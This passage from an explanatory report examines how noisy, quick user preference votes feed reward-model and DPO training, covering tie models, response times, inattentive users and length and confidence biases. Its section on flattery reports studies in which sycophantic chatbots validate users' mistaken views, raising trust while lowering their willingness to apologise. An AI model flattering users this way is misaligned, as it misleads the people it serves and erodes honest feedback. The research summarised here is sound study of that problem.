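P(B chosen) = sigmoid(r_B − r_A − α)
P(tie)      = 1 − P(A chosen) − P(B chosen)
```

Setting the threshold α to 0 gives the Bradley-Terry model. With α = 1.1, outputs with equal scores tie half the time. If A scores 2 points higher than B, users choose A 71% of the time, call a tie 25% of the time and choose B 4% of the time.

Roger Davidson's 1970 alternative makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the chances that A wins and that B wins. Unlike Rao and Kupper's formula, it keeps the odds of A against B the same as in the Bradley-Terry model.

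Both formulas treat a tie as evidence that two scores are close. A "both are bad" vote instead means that both outputs are poor. Chen, Zheng and Zhu model it with a separate threshold, where the voter rejects both answers if even the better one falls below an acceptable level. Recording the vote as an ordinary tie would pull the two scores together but could not lower both.

### Training with ties and degrees of preference

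Chen, Yang and colleagues built both tie formulas into DPO and tested them on translation and summarisation. For the translation tests, they generated 32 translations of each sentence, scored them automatically, and treated the two with the closest scores as a tie. Adding these ties to the training data for ordinary DPO, with the higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the results worse. Trained on the same data, the versions of DPO with tie formulas did about as well as ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs, while staying closer to the original model.

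The new versions were also better at recognising ties. In one translation test, ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs correctly classified 87% of new clear pairs but only 33% of ties. The Rao-Kupper version correctly classified about 75% of clear pairs and 72% of ties. Ordinary DPO often strongly preferred one of two nearly equal translations, as one would expect after training only on pairs with a clear winner. These ties came from automatic scores, however, so the results may not apply to ties from users who press a tie button out of boredom.

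Developers have often recorded how strongly people prefer one output over another, then discarded much of that information. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale but reduced the answers to a binary signal for the reward model. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), Meta recorded four levels of strength for Llama 3, then treated the top two as the same and discarded the rest. In the paper's experiments with two, three and five levels, reward models trained on finer labels were more accurate, including on types of data absent from their training.

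HelpSteer2-Preference tests more directly how to use preference strength. Three to five annotators judged each pair, marking one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or neither as valid. The team left out the "neither" verdicts, averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair and rounded the result. Annotators could not call a tie, but disagreement between them still gave 22% of the pairs an average of zero, and the team excluded those too. It also dropped the 10% of tasks with the widest disagreement.

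Wang and colleagues compared three ways of training a reward model on the remaining pairs. The standard method ignored how strong each preference was. The second required a larger score gap for stronger preferences. The third multiplied the loss on each pair by the preference's strength, so a "much better" pair counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, the first two methods both scored 91.5 and the third scored 92.7. Compared with the standard method, the third did better on difficult chat questions (83.5 against 80.3) and safety (93.2 against 90.5), but worse on reasoning (96.0 against 97.9). *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used the third method again.

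The benefit was harder to see in a finished chatbot. When Wang and colleagues applied the same three methods to DPO, the models scored between 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult questions graded by another AI model, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Several paid annotators had also labelled the strength of preference for each pair, so the team could average out some of the differences in how people use the scale. A developer with only one casual user's choice per pair can't do this.

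## How noisy are quick choices, and what does the noise cost?

A casual user's choice can differ from what most people would choose for three unrelated reasons.

Suppose most people slightly prefer the short answer about the wine stain, but one user picks the long one. The user may have tapped without reading, or may have read both answers, found them hard to tell apart, and would pick the short one if the same pair came up tomorrow. Or the user may like detailed instructions and would pick the long answer every time, which is a stable difference of taste, not a mistake. Careless clicks and judgements the same person would not repeat are random noise as long as they favour neither kind of answer, so they average out over enough choices.

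### How often people agree

Agreement rates combine the effects of all three causes. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while random choices would give 50%. Very different groups could produce that figure. They could share the same tastes but each choose at random on about a third of the pairs. They could judge every pair carefully, with about 16% preferring the less popular answer in each pair. Or they could agree unanimously on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest.

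The usual quality checks on paid annotators can help tell whether a casual user has stable tastes, is undecided or is careless. Showing someone the same pair again separates stable tastes from choices that vary by chance. Showing pairs with one plainly broken output then separates careless people from undecided ones, because an undecided person still rejects the broken output.

Agreement among Arena's voters is harder to measure. The site doesn't pay its voters or ask them to register, as Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Each voter normally compares two new answers to their own question, so nobody else judges the same pair. Experts can judge a sample of those pairs again, but that tests whether voters agree with experts, not with one another.

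People agree more when the question is narrower. In *Pref-GRPO*, a paper on training image generators, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked five annotators yes-or-no questions about whether an image met one specific requirement of its prompt. Agreement averaged 92% across 400 questions, from 85% for logical reasoning to 96% for style. These questions didn't ask for preferences, and the people and material differed from InstructGPT's. Still, people probably disagree about which chatbot answer is "better" partly because the question is vague.

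### How long people take

Copilot Arena provides some of the best timing data from people at work. It shows programmers two code completions, one above the other. They press Tab to accept the top one or Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or keep typing to ignore both. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Copilot Arena* that 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes over three months. The median vote came 7 seconds after the completions appeared.

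Chi and colleagues take this as a sign that users considered both completions and did not accept everything immediately. That is plausible, since a completion has at most 20 lines by default and the chosen one goes straight into the programmer's file. But half the votes took less than 7 seconds, and we can't tell from the time alone whether someone looked at both. We also can't infer much about chatbots from this figure. At 250 words a minute, reading two 250-word answers takes two minutes, while someone can read only about 30 words in 7 seconds.

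People were also less likely to vote when the completions took longer to arrive. The editor shows neither completion until both are ready, so the slower model determines the delay. Chi and colleagues cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds by changing how they paired models. Even so, the system served more than 4.5 million suggestions and collected only 11,604 votes. If each pair counts as two suggestions, about one pair in 200 led to a vote.

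Tab is easier to press than Shift+Tab, so some users may accept the top completion out of habit. Chi and colleagues randomised the order of the completions to keep this habit from biasing the model ranking. A user who always presses Tab then picks each model about half the time, so their votes add random noise to the ranking but no information about which model is better.

### Why a fast choice is ambiguous

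A very fast choice can mean that the comparison was easy or that the user read nothing. The drift-diffusion model, a standard account of choice in psychology, shows why speed alone can't distinguish the two. It assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence about two options, A and B. A running total of the evidence starts at zero, rises when the evidence favours A and falls when it favours B. The person chooses A if the total reaches an upper boundary b first, and B if it reaches −b first. The total's average rate of change, v, represents how strongly the person prefers A.

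Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how this connects to the Bradley-Terry model. If a developer ignores the times, the choices follow the same logistic curve:

```
P(A chosen)  = sigmoid(2bv)
average time = (b / v) · tanh(bv)       (b² when v = 0)
```

Here tanh is another S-shaped curve, running from −1 to 1. A higher boundary means a more careful person, who waits for more evidence. With time in arbitrary units, the formulas give:

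| User and comparison | b | v | Picks A | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, equal outputs | 1 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Careful, A somewhat better | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Careful, A obviously better | 1 | 4 | over 99.9% | 0.25 |
| Hasty, equal outputs | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Hasty, A somewhat better | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 |

A careful user with an obvious choice and a hasty user with two equal outputs both have an average decision time of 0.25, but the careful user is almost always right and the hasty user is guessing. A user who taps without reading is an extreme case of haste, with a boundary close to zero.

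Reading time also makes response times harder to interpret. Some versions of the model add a fixed "non-decision time" for taking in the options. With long chatbot answers, reading could take up most of the response time, which would then depend more on the length of the answers than on the strength of the preference. A developer could discard choices made faster than anyone could read both answers, but this would also remove some good ones, since a user needs only a second to reject an answer in the wrong language.

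### Using response times in training

Response times can still help, because choices alone measure strong preferences poorly. In the model, a careful user picks A 98% of the time when v is 2 and over 99.9% of the time when v is 4. Distinguishing these two cases by choices alone takes well over a hundred votes, but the average response time falls by about half, from 0.48 when v is 2 to 0.25 when v is 4.

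*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly decides what to try next and learns from the result. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) studied robust loss functions that use response times. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to learn how strong preferences are. It cites earlier evidence that response times improve both bandit methods and predictions of new choices, but cautions that the link between response speed and preference strength is complicated.

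The formulas also suggest combining the two signals by counting each choice of A as 1 and each choice of B as −1, then dividing the average choice by the average response time. The result is v/b, which is proportional to the strength of the preference. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a similar result to adapt a reward model to new people. It argues that choices alone cannot always do this and that adding response times solves the problem, but it assumes that everyone has the same boundary.

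Echenique and colleagues use response times to average the preferences of people with different tastes, even if each anonymous person makes only one choice. Suppose everybody has a boundary of 1, 60% of people mildly prefer A (v = 1) and 40% strongly prefer B (v = −3). A then gets 53% of the votes, although the average preference is −0.6, in favour of B. The people who prefer B also choose more than twice as fast, at 0.33 against 0.76 on average. Echenique and colleagues give faster choices more weight, using a formula whose average result equals the average preference:

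```
estimated average preference = average over choices of  z · w(t)
```

The choice z is 1 for A and −1 for B. The weight w(t) depends on the response time t and the shared boundary, which the method estimates from the response times.

One test of the method used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The researchers estimated how much the size of the reward and the length of the delay mattered to each person. They checked how closely a pooled estimate from anonymous choices matched the average of those individual estimates, on a measure where 1 is a perfect match in direction. With 5,000 choices, the method scored about 0.998, against 0.993 to 0.994 for Bradley-Terry, the ordinary method, which left little room for improvement. Comparing two rewards also takes far less reading than comparing two chatbot answers.

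Careless users could do more harm under this method than under an ordinary count. With a boundary of 1, a choice at time 0.5 has a weight of about 1, and a choice at time 0.1 has a weight of about 9. If someone taps at random at time 0.1, the formula treats the tap as a very strong preference. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that people may differ in how cautious they are, and discuss adjustments. They also note that standard preference datasets don't yet record response times, although recording them would take almost no effort.

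### What inattention costs

Cai and Li leave time out and describe each user by a single number, the attentiveness a:

```
P(choose A) = 1/2 + a(p − 1/2)
```

Here p is the share of all people who prefer A. A user with a = 1 picks A with probability p, and a user with a = 0 picks between the two at random. If 60% of people prefer A, users with an attentiveness of 0.5 pick it only 55% of the time.

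This small change has a large effect on how many votes a developer needs. The typical random error in a vote share, called the standard error, is about 0.5/√n for n votes. To put the expected share two standard errors away from an even split, a developer needs:

```
n = 1 / ( a(p − 1/2) )²
```

With p = 0.6, this takes about 100 votes when a = 1, 400 when a = 0.5, and 2,500 when a = 0.2. Even with that many votes, the measured share clears two standard errors only about half the time, because it can fall above or below its expected value. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many votes in each case.

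A company with millions of users may easily collect four times as many votes, but more votes don't correct the way noise changes the scores. With a = 0.5, even an answer that everyone prefers gets only 75% of the votes, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 1.1. The gap for an answer that 60% of people prefer shrinks by half, from 0.41 to 0.20, while the gap for one that 95% prefer shrinks by two thirds, from 2.9 to 1.0. The answers stay in the right order, but serious faults look more like minor ones. A developer can strengthen the training signal by lowering β, but that doesn't restore the original proportions between the gaps.

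Cai and Li suggest that users may also pay less attention when answers are long and detailed, and more when there is a clear right answer. If so, preferences between long answers would appear weaker than equally strong preferences between short ones.

### Finding the careless users

Cai and Li try to identify inattentive users from their choices alone. Every side-by-side prompt shows one output from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's output 74% of the time, a user who picks it only half the time may be choosing at random. Someone who picks it 62% of the time gets an attentiveness of (0.62 − 0.50)/(0.74 − 0.50), or 0.5.

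With only 50 choices per user, these individual estimates are unreliable, so Cai and Li also estimate how attentiveness varies across all users. They use expectation-maximization, which starts with a guess, for example that 80% of users are attentive (a = 0.98) and 20% are careless (a = 0.2). The first step calculates how likely each user is to belong to each group. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's output 74% of the time, a user who picks it 37 times out of 50 is over 99% likely to be attentive. With 32 picks the probability is about 76%, and with 27 it is about 5%. The second step uses these probabilities to revise the size and average attentiveness of each group. The algorithm repeats both steps until the estimates barely change, and the developer then drops the users who seem least attentive.

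A developer can't tell from the choices alone how good the stronger model is. If users pick it 60% of the time, they may all be attentive and prefer it 60% of the time, or they may have an attentiveness of 0.2 and prefer it every time. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts judge a few tens of pairs to estimate the true win rate. With 30 pairs, the estimate of a true win rate of 74% has a standard error of about 8 points, so the estimated attentiveness of a user who picks the stronger model 62% of the time could easily be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.75. This error matters less if the developer only ranks the users and keeps the top 80%, as Cai and Li did in their main experiments.

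In those experiments, 400 simulated users labelled 50 pairs each, and Cai and Li trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the labels with DPO. They used prompts from two public datasets and tried two kinds of user population. One consisted of the attentive and careless groups above, and the other had a smooth spread of attentiveness averaging 0.75. The table shows how often the trained model beat the untrained one:

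| Prompts | Simulated users | All labels | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Two groups | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | Smooth spread | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | Two groups | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Smooth spread | 67% | 68% |

Filtering helped in all four cases, although in one it added only a point. Training on all the labels also beat the untrained model every time, so this amount of random noise reduced the benefit of training but did not eliminate it. Removing a few users was enough when most were attentive, but stricter filtering worked better when more were careless.

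The filtering method depends on how much stronger one model is than the other. In the UltraFeedback experiment with a smooth spread, the stronger model won 98% of comparisons. When Cai and Li used a closer pair, with a win rate of 74%, filtering raised the result from 60% to 64%. When both outputs came from the same model, the result stayed at 59%, because attentive and careless users both pick each side half the time. Filtering by the users' true attentiveness, which can be known only in a simulation, would have given 67%.

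A reward model simulated every user in these experiments. When a simulated user was paying attention, the model picked the output it scored higher. Cai and Li say they use this reward model throughout the paper, so it probably also judged the win rates, which would favour models trained on its choices. Two standard benchmarks provide a more independent check. Filtering raised scores by 0.4 to 1.2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 0.5 to 2.5 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

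### Careful users with unusual tastes

A filter like this may also remove attentive people who disagree with the majority. When all users make the same number of choices, ranking them by estimated attentiveness is the same as ranking them by how often they pick the stronger model. Suppose 1,000 users all read carefully. 800 of them pick the stronger model 90% of the time, but the other 200 like the weaker model's style and pick the stronger one only 10% of the time. Overall, the stronger model wins 74% of the votes. Keeping the top 80% of users removes those 200 and raises the stronger model's share to 90% and the Bradley-Terry gap from about 1 to 2.2. This increase is a systematic bias, because none of the discarded votes was careless.

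The simulation couldn't reveal this problem because it used the same reward model for every user, which gave them all the same taste. A developer could keep some of these people by looking for choices that differ clearly from coin tosses. Someone who picks the stronger model 5 times out of 50 is not guessing, yet Cai and Li's model restricts attentiveness to values from 0 to 1 and gives that person a value near 0. This check could still miss a user who prefers one model's code and the other's essays, since that user could easily pick each model half the time. Cai and Li suggest grouping prompts by topic, which would help here but not when people want different things from the same question.

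A larger gap between the models weakens the objection. If the weaker model writes nonsense, few attentive people will prefer it. But then users have to read that nonsense, and the main model learns little from the pairs about choosing between two good answers. Cai and Li also cite earlier work showing that too large a gap can make DPO less effective.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Researchers can also measure how much noise harms training by deliberately reversing some labels and training on the result. Cai and Li cite an early study of preference noise in language models (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), among others, as evidence that noisy data significantly harms training. Wang, Li and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion with images in *Pref-GRPO*.

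Their method generates eight images for each prompt. A reward model compares every pair, and each image's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. In the noisy version, they reversed each verdict with a probability of 10%:

| Test | Before training | With 10% flipped | Without flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniGenBench | 61.30 | 67.92 | 69.46 |
| T2I-CompBench | 48.17 | 51.03 | 51.85 |
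| GenEval | 62.92 | 70.12 | 70.53 |

All three tests measure how well images follow their prompts. Flipping reduced the improvement by about a fifth on the first two and by only 5% on the third.

Several features of this method limit the damage from flipped comparisons. An image that would have won all seven comparisons still wins 90% of them on average, and one that would have lost them all wins 10%, so the gap shrinks but the expected order doesn't change. The training algorithm then rescales the rewards according to how far apart they are, which largely restores the gap. The flips are also new each time, so a mistake in one training step doesn't carry over to the next. By contrast, a log of casual users' clicks usually has one label per pair, so DPO repeats the same errors each time it trains on the log.

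The two results don't contradict each other, because *Pref-GRPO* flipped the predictions of a reward model that was already trained. It did not test the effect of training the reward model on people's wrong labels.

The amount of noise matters too. Wang, Li and colleagues describe 10% noise as roughly typical of human disagreement about images. Two people who each give the less popular answer 10% of the time would agree on 82% of pairs, whereas the InstructGPT contractors agreed on 73%. Users with an attentiveness of 0.5 would get 25% of even the most obvious pairs wrong.

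Flipping labels at random resembles careless clicking, because it affects obvious pairs as often as close ones. People are more likely to choose differently a second time when the two outputs are nearly equal, and a wrong label does less harm in those cases. An experiment that flips labels at random may therefore overstate the harm from users who are simply unsure.

### Training methods that expect mistakes

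One way to allow for wrong labels in training is to assume that a small share of choices are random. Christiano and colleagues assumed 10%. If a user's finger slips and picks an output that scores 8 points lower than the other, the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for that label is 8, which pushes the scores strongly in the wrong direction. If 10% of choices are coin tosses, every output has at least a 5% chance of being chosen, so the loss is only about 3 and the label barely changes the scores.

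Noise-tolerant versions of DPO, such as the one that Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), instead correct for the flips on average. If a known share e of the labels is wrong, a standard correction is:

```
corrected loss = [ (1 − e) · loss(label as recorded)
                 − e · loss(label reversed) ] / (1 − 2e)
```

Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the correct labels. When the flip rate e is 0.1, each recorded label has a weight of 1.125 and its reverse has a weight of −0.125. When e is 0.25, the weights are 1.5 and −0.5, so each label has a larger effect and the result depends more on which labels happened to be flipped. As e approaches 0.5, the weights grow in size without limit, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about the correct ones.

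The developer must also know e, and e must be the same for every pair. Disagreement between users is a poor estimate of e because some of it comes from differences in taste. If 80% of users consistently prefer short answers and 20% prefer detailed ones, a developer who treats the 20% as mistakes will set e to 0.2. The corrected share for short answers is then (0.8 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4), or 100%, so the model is trained as if no users wanted detail.

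## What do quick choices favour, and do experts agree?

Random noise makes preferences look weaker than they are. Systematic bias can reverse them, and collecting more votes does nothing to shrink it.

Suppose the short answer about the wine stain really is better. Users who read both answers and then tried the advice would choose it about 57% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.3. At a glance, though, the long answer looks more thorough, and to a user in a hurry that impression is worth 0.5 points. The recorded choices then follow:

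```
P(short chosen) = sigmoid(quality gap − bonus for length)
                = sigmoid(0.3 − 0.5) = 45%
```

After 100 votes the standard error is about 5 points, so the developer can't be sure which answer users prefer. After 10,000 votes it is half a point, and the developer can be almost certain that users prefer the long one. The extra votes have made the developer more confident of the wrong conclusion. The usual formula for the error in an estimate shows why:

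```
mean squared error = bias² + (variance of one vote) / n
```

Only the second term shrinks as the number of votes n grows. The bias here stays at about 12 percentage points, even after a million votes. If voters had only been inattentive, the short answer would have stayed ahead.

Calling a preference a bias requires a standard to measure it against. In this example, the standard is what the same users would choose after trying the advice. Researchers also use factual accuracy, expert judgement, or the effect of the advice on what people do next. Evidence that people favour long answers doesn't by itself show that they are wrong to do so.

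### Length, layout and the first few lines

Arena's votes suggest that length affects users' choices much more than formatting does. In 2024 LMArena, which runs the site, added answer length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases to its Bradley-Terry formula. For a difference of one standard deviation, the coefficient for length was about 0.25, while the others were around 0.03 or less. Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer would therefore win about 56% of the time, and one with more lists by the same measure would win less than 51%.

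The judges were visitors choosing between two answers to their own questions, so they resemble casual users more than hired annotators do. The small figures for layout apply to answers of equal length. Because answers with many headings and lists tend to be long, a preference for heavy formatting might appear in the results as a preference for length.

The coefficient doesn't show why people chose the longer answers. Some of those answers may have been longer because they contained something useful, such as the warning about bleach.

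The evidence that quick choices favour a strong opening is more indirect. Half of Copilot Arena's votes came within 7 seconds, long enough to read about 30 words of prose. Anyone who chooses between two chatbot answers that quickly has judged the opening lines and perhaps the shape of the rest. If the question is how to remove a wine stain, an answer that starts "Blot the stain, don't rub it" has an advantage over one that starts with the chemistry of wine, whatever comes later. A direct test would swap the first paragraphs of the two answers and see whether users' choices followed the opening or the body.

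### Confident tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking and colleagues (2023) had language models write outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Crowd workers, who are paid for small online tasks, rated the outputs one at a time instead of choosing between pairs. They gave more assertive outputs higher ratings and, compared with the researchers' own judgements, were worse at finding the factual errors in them.

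That second result makes the preference for confidence look like a bias. Preferring confident outputs would be sensible if they were more accurate, but here the tone led people to overlook errors. Their overall ratings did reflect many kinds of error, but gave too little weight to false statements and inconsistencies.

In the wine example, one answer might say that cold water will remove the stain, and another that it usually helps if the stain is fresh. The second answer is more accurate, but a quick reader may mistake the qualification for ignorance. The user also can't check either claim before voting, because they haven't tried cold water on the jumper yet.

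### Agreement and flattery

In an early study of whether people prefer answers that agree with them, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) analysed HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which crowd workers chose the more helpful of two answers. They described each pair by 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and used logistic regression to see which features predicted the choice. With the other features held equal, the choices "somewhat" favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs. A reward model that they examined separately favoured both these answers and truthful ones.

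Agreement isn't always flattery. A chatbot should agree, for example, with a user who says that hot water shrinks wool. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish flattery from warranted agreement. An AI grader first judged whether the user's claim was valid, then placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check of 398 examples, the grader matched human verdicts about 92% of the time.

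They applied it to three sets of human choices. HH-RLHF's crowd workers were pretending to be the person who had asked the question. Arena's visitors had asked their own. The third set, Community Alignment, has annotators from five countries choosing among four answers, which the researchers split into pairs. The table shows how much more often the chosen answer was the more validating one than the less validating one, in percentage points:

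| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The two answers were equally validating in 40% of pairs in HH-RLHF, 52% in Arena and 70% in Community Alignment. In the other pairs, people picked the more validating answer 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. They regard this as evidence against the simple explanation that people's choices teach models to flatter.

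Arena's results on invalid moral claims are less reassuring, and its voters are the closest of the three groups to casual users. When a user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, the gap in favour of validation was 23 points on Arena and only 3 among HH-RLHF's crowd workers. The gap also rose with the stakes on Arena, from 7.8 points when the user's claim mattered little to 16.3 when it mattered a lot, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. The crowd workers may have found correction easier to accept because they were only playing the part of the user being corrected.

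That interpretation is tentative. The researchers reported any category with more than 100 examples, so this one may have had only slightly more than that, in which case the standard error on the 23-point gap would be about 7 points. Arena's pairs also usually come from two different companies' models, so the more validating answer may have differed from the other in many other ways.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three studies with 2,405 people in the United States. They randomly assigned each person to an AI that endorsed the user's behaviour or one that disapproved of it. Participants rated the AI they were assigned rather than choosing between two. They were neither experts nor quite casual users, although in the last study 800 of them discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of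 chat.

Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted that AI 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced they had been right, by 25% in the live chats and by 43% and 62% in the two studies with invented conflicts. They were less willing to apologise or put things right, by 10% in the live chats and by 21% and 28% in the studies with invented conflicts. When Cheng and colleagues asked people to write to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones.

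One objection is that the endorsing AI might sometimes have been right. For the invented conflicts, the researchers used situations from a Reddit forum whose members had already judged the user to be in the wrong, but nobody had judged the real conflicts. Because participants were randomly assigned, the two groups should have been equally at fault on average, yet their views of their own behaviour differed depending on which chatbot they got. We can't tell which group was closer to the truth. The study also had no neutral AI, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

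One of the studies also tested the effects of warmth and endorsement separately. Some participants read replies in a warm, human-like style and others read them in a flat, machine-like one. Style didn't significantly affect quality ratings or people's willingness to return, but endorsement affected both, so people weren't just responding to a friendly manner.

In a similar experiment, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026, Hall and Hart had 438 people each discuss a relationship problem of their choice with one chatbot. The chatbot either validated their thinking, challenged it or behaved as a popular model does by default. According to a Korean article by Lee (2026), *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It's people who choose the AI that agrees"), those who got the validating chatbot enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who got the challenging one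 wrote longer messages, explained their thinking in more depth and felt they had learned more. The default chatbot's effects were close to those of the validating one. Lee gives no effect sizes, and notes that the experiment didn't test whether anyone went on to make better decisions.

Like Cheng and colleagues' participants, these people each used only one chatbot. Someone who sees an agreeable answer next to a challenging one might notice the flattery, or might just choose the more pleasant one. Hall and Hart's results also suggest that the wording of the question matters. "Which response do you prefer?" encourages users to reward the conversation they enjoyed, while "Which response taught you more?" might lead them to choose the other one.

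People notice flattery when it is heavy. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes a study in which participants grew sceptical of a chatbot that changed its opinion to match theirs and complimented them excessively. When it changed its opinion without the compliments, they often missed the change and in many cases thought the chatbot more authentic. Training on users' choices could therefore remove the excessive compliments without stopping the chatbot from changing its opinions to match users'.

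The part of flattery that users enjoy may differ from the part that harms them. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average* reports on experiments in which flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. In the third experiment, one-sided facts caused most of the change in attitudes, while validation caused the enjoyment. Participants tended to see the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. If these results hold up, a chatbot could acknowledge how a user feels and still present both sides, though some users might vote against it because it seemed biased.

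### Colour and polish in pictures

People can judge a picture faster than a page of text, but quick judgements favour features that are easy to see. In Midjourney's grid of small images, people can easily see strong colour, high contrast and smooth surfaces, but they may miss a sixth finger or a misspelt sign. Raters on its ranking page judge beauty, so they may prefer a dramatic sunset to an accurate picture of a dull afternoon.

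People choosing a television in a shop have long faced a similar problem. Many sets have a bright, saturated "vivid" or "store" mode that helps them stand out beside others. Reviewers routinely advise people to turn it off at home, where a colour setting that wins a brief side-by-side comparison can be tiring over a two-hour film.

The comparison with televisions shows how such a bias could arise, but not how large it is in image generators. A researcher could easily measure it by making copies of one generated picture that differ only in saturation, then recording which copy people choose at a glance and which they would still choose after a week with it on their wall. If the two choices matched, the preference for strong colour would appear to be a matter of taste.

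Visual polish raises the same problem. Someone who wants a poster may be right to pick the glossy image, but someone who wants a convincing holiday snapshot may also pick it and later find that it looks artificial. If the developer pools their choices without regard to what each person requested, both count in favour of glossy images.

### Poems, stories and facts

Lay readers like AI-generated poems. Porter and Machery (2024), *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, compared poems by famous poets with ChatGPT's imitations of their work. In one experiment, 696 people rated single poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, emotion, rhythm and originality. According to Nature Asia, the publisher's press site, the researchers told one group that a person had written the poems, another that an AI had, and a third nothing. The third group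 rated the AI poems more favourably than the human ones. The group told that an AI was the author gave lower ratings on 13 of the 14 qualities, whoever had written the poem.

Porter and Machery suggest that AI poems are easier for non-experts to understand, and that readers mistake the complexity of human poems for incoherence. This would fit a general tendency for quick judgements to favour whatever is easiest to take in. Their experiment had no panel of experts rating the same poems, so it can't show how much lay and expert opinion differ.

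Davis (2024) judges the poetry harshly in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, though Davis is a computer scientist, not a literary scholar. A poetry professor quoted in the University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?* is more relaxed, and thinks the result might simply be a matter of taste.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) directly compares expert and lay judgments of fiction. Writers with graduate training in creative writing and several leading chatbots imitated 50 award-winning authors in short passages. Expert and lay readers then chose between pairs without knowing who had written what. When the chatbots worked from instructions and examples alone, the experts strongly preferred the human writing, but lay readers did not share this preference. The experts' odds ratio for choosing the AI passage on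 quality was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference.

A developer who trained on the lay readers' choices would therefore have had little reason to fix what the experts objected to, which was partly the density of clichés. But the experts came to prefer the AI passages when Chakrabarty and colleagues trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style. Lay readers' preferences moved in the same direction. Because the two groups largely agreed after this further training, a gap measured on one model's output may not apply to another's.

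Finding factual errors is hard even for people who have no other task, though it should be an easier case for experts because there is usually a right answer. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) used crowd workers who had passed a qualification test and were paid about $12 an hour to look for mistakes in AI summaries. They found errors in 71% of the 2,561 summaries. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.56 on whether a summary added information that wasn't in the original text, but only 0.19 on whether it misrepresented the original.

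To find a misrepresentation in a summary of a report, a reader has to compare the two line by line. Casual users usually ask a chatbot for a summary so that they don't have to read the report. Their choice between two summaries can reflect clarity, length and tone, but it can reflect accuracy only if they already know the contents or a mistake is absurd enough to notice. The low agreement score is also a reason for caution about hired judges, who did not come close to agreeing even though they were screened and paid.

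### When is a preference a mistake?

Users have an advantage over both experts and hired annotators because they know what they wanted from their own questions. A textile conservator might mark down the short answer about the jumper for ignoring the type of dye, but the user may have been at a sink with guests in the next room, wanting to know whether to rub or blot. Similarly, Chakrabarty and colleagues' experts judged how well a passage imitated a famous author, a standard few people apply to a story they read for fun.

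Clear layout can help users in ways that a tired expert reading hundreds of answers won't appreciate. A numbered list, for example, lets someone in the middle of a task find their place again. Warmth can also help, for instance when a person has just had bad news and already knows the facts. Replacing users' choices with experts' would remove some biases but add others, because experts have their own tastes. Graduates of creative writing courses, for example, may share preferences they picked up there.

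One way to tell whether a choice was a mistake or a real preference is to give people the information they lacked and ask them again. Suppose a user picks the eight-step answer and then learns that five of the steps do nothing. If they switch to the short answer, they had wrongly taken length as a sign of usefulness. If they stay with the long one because they find it reassuring, that looks more like a real preference. The same test works for confidence. Few people will be glad that an answer sounded sure once they learn it was false.

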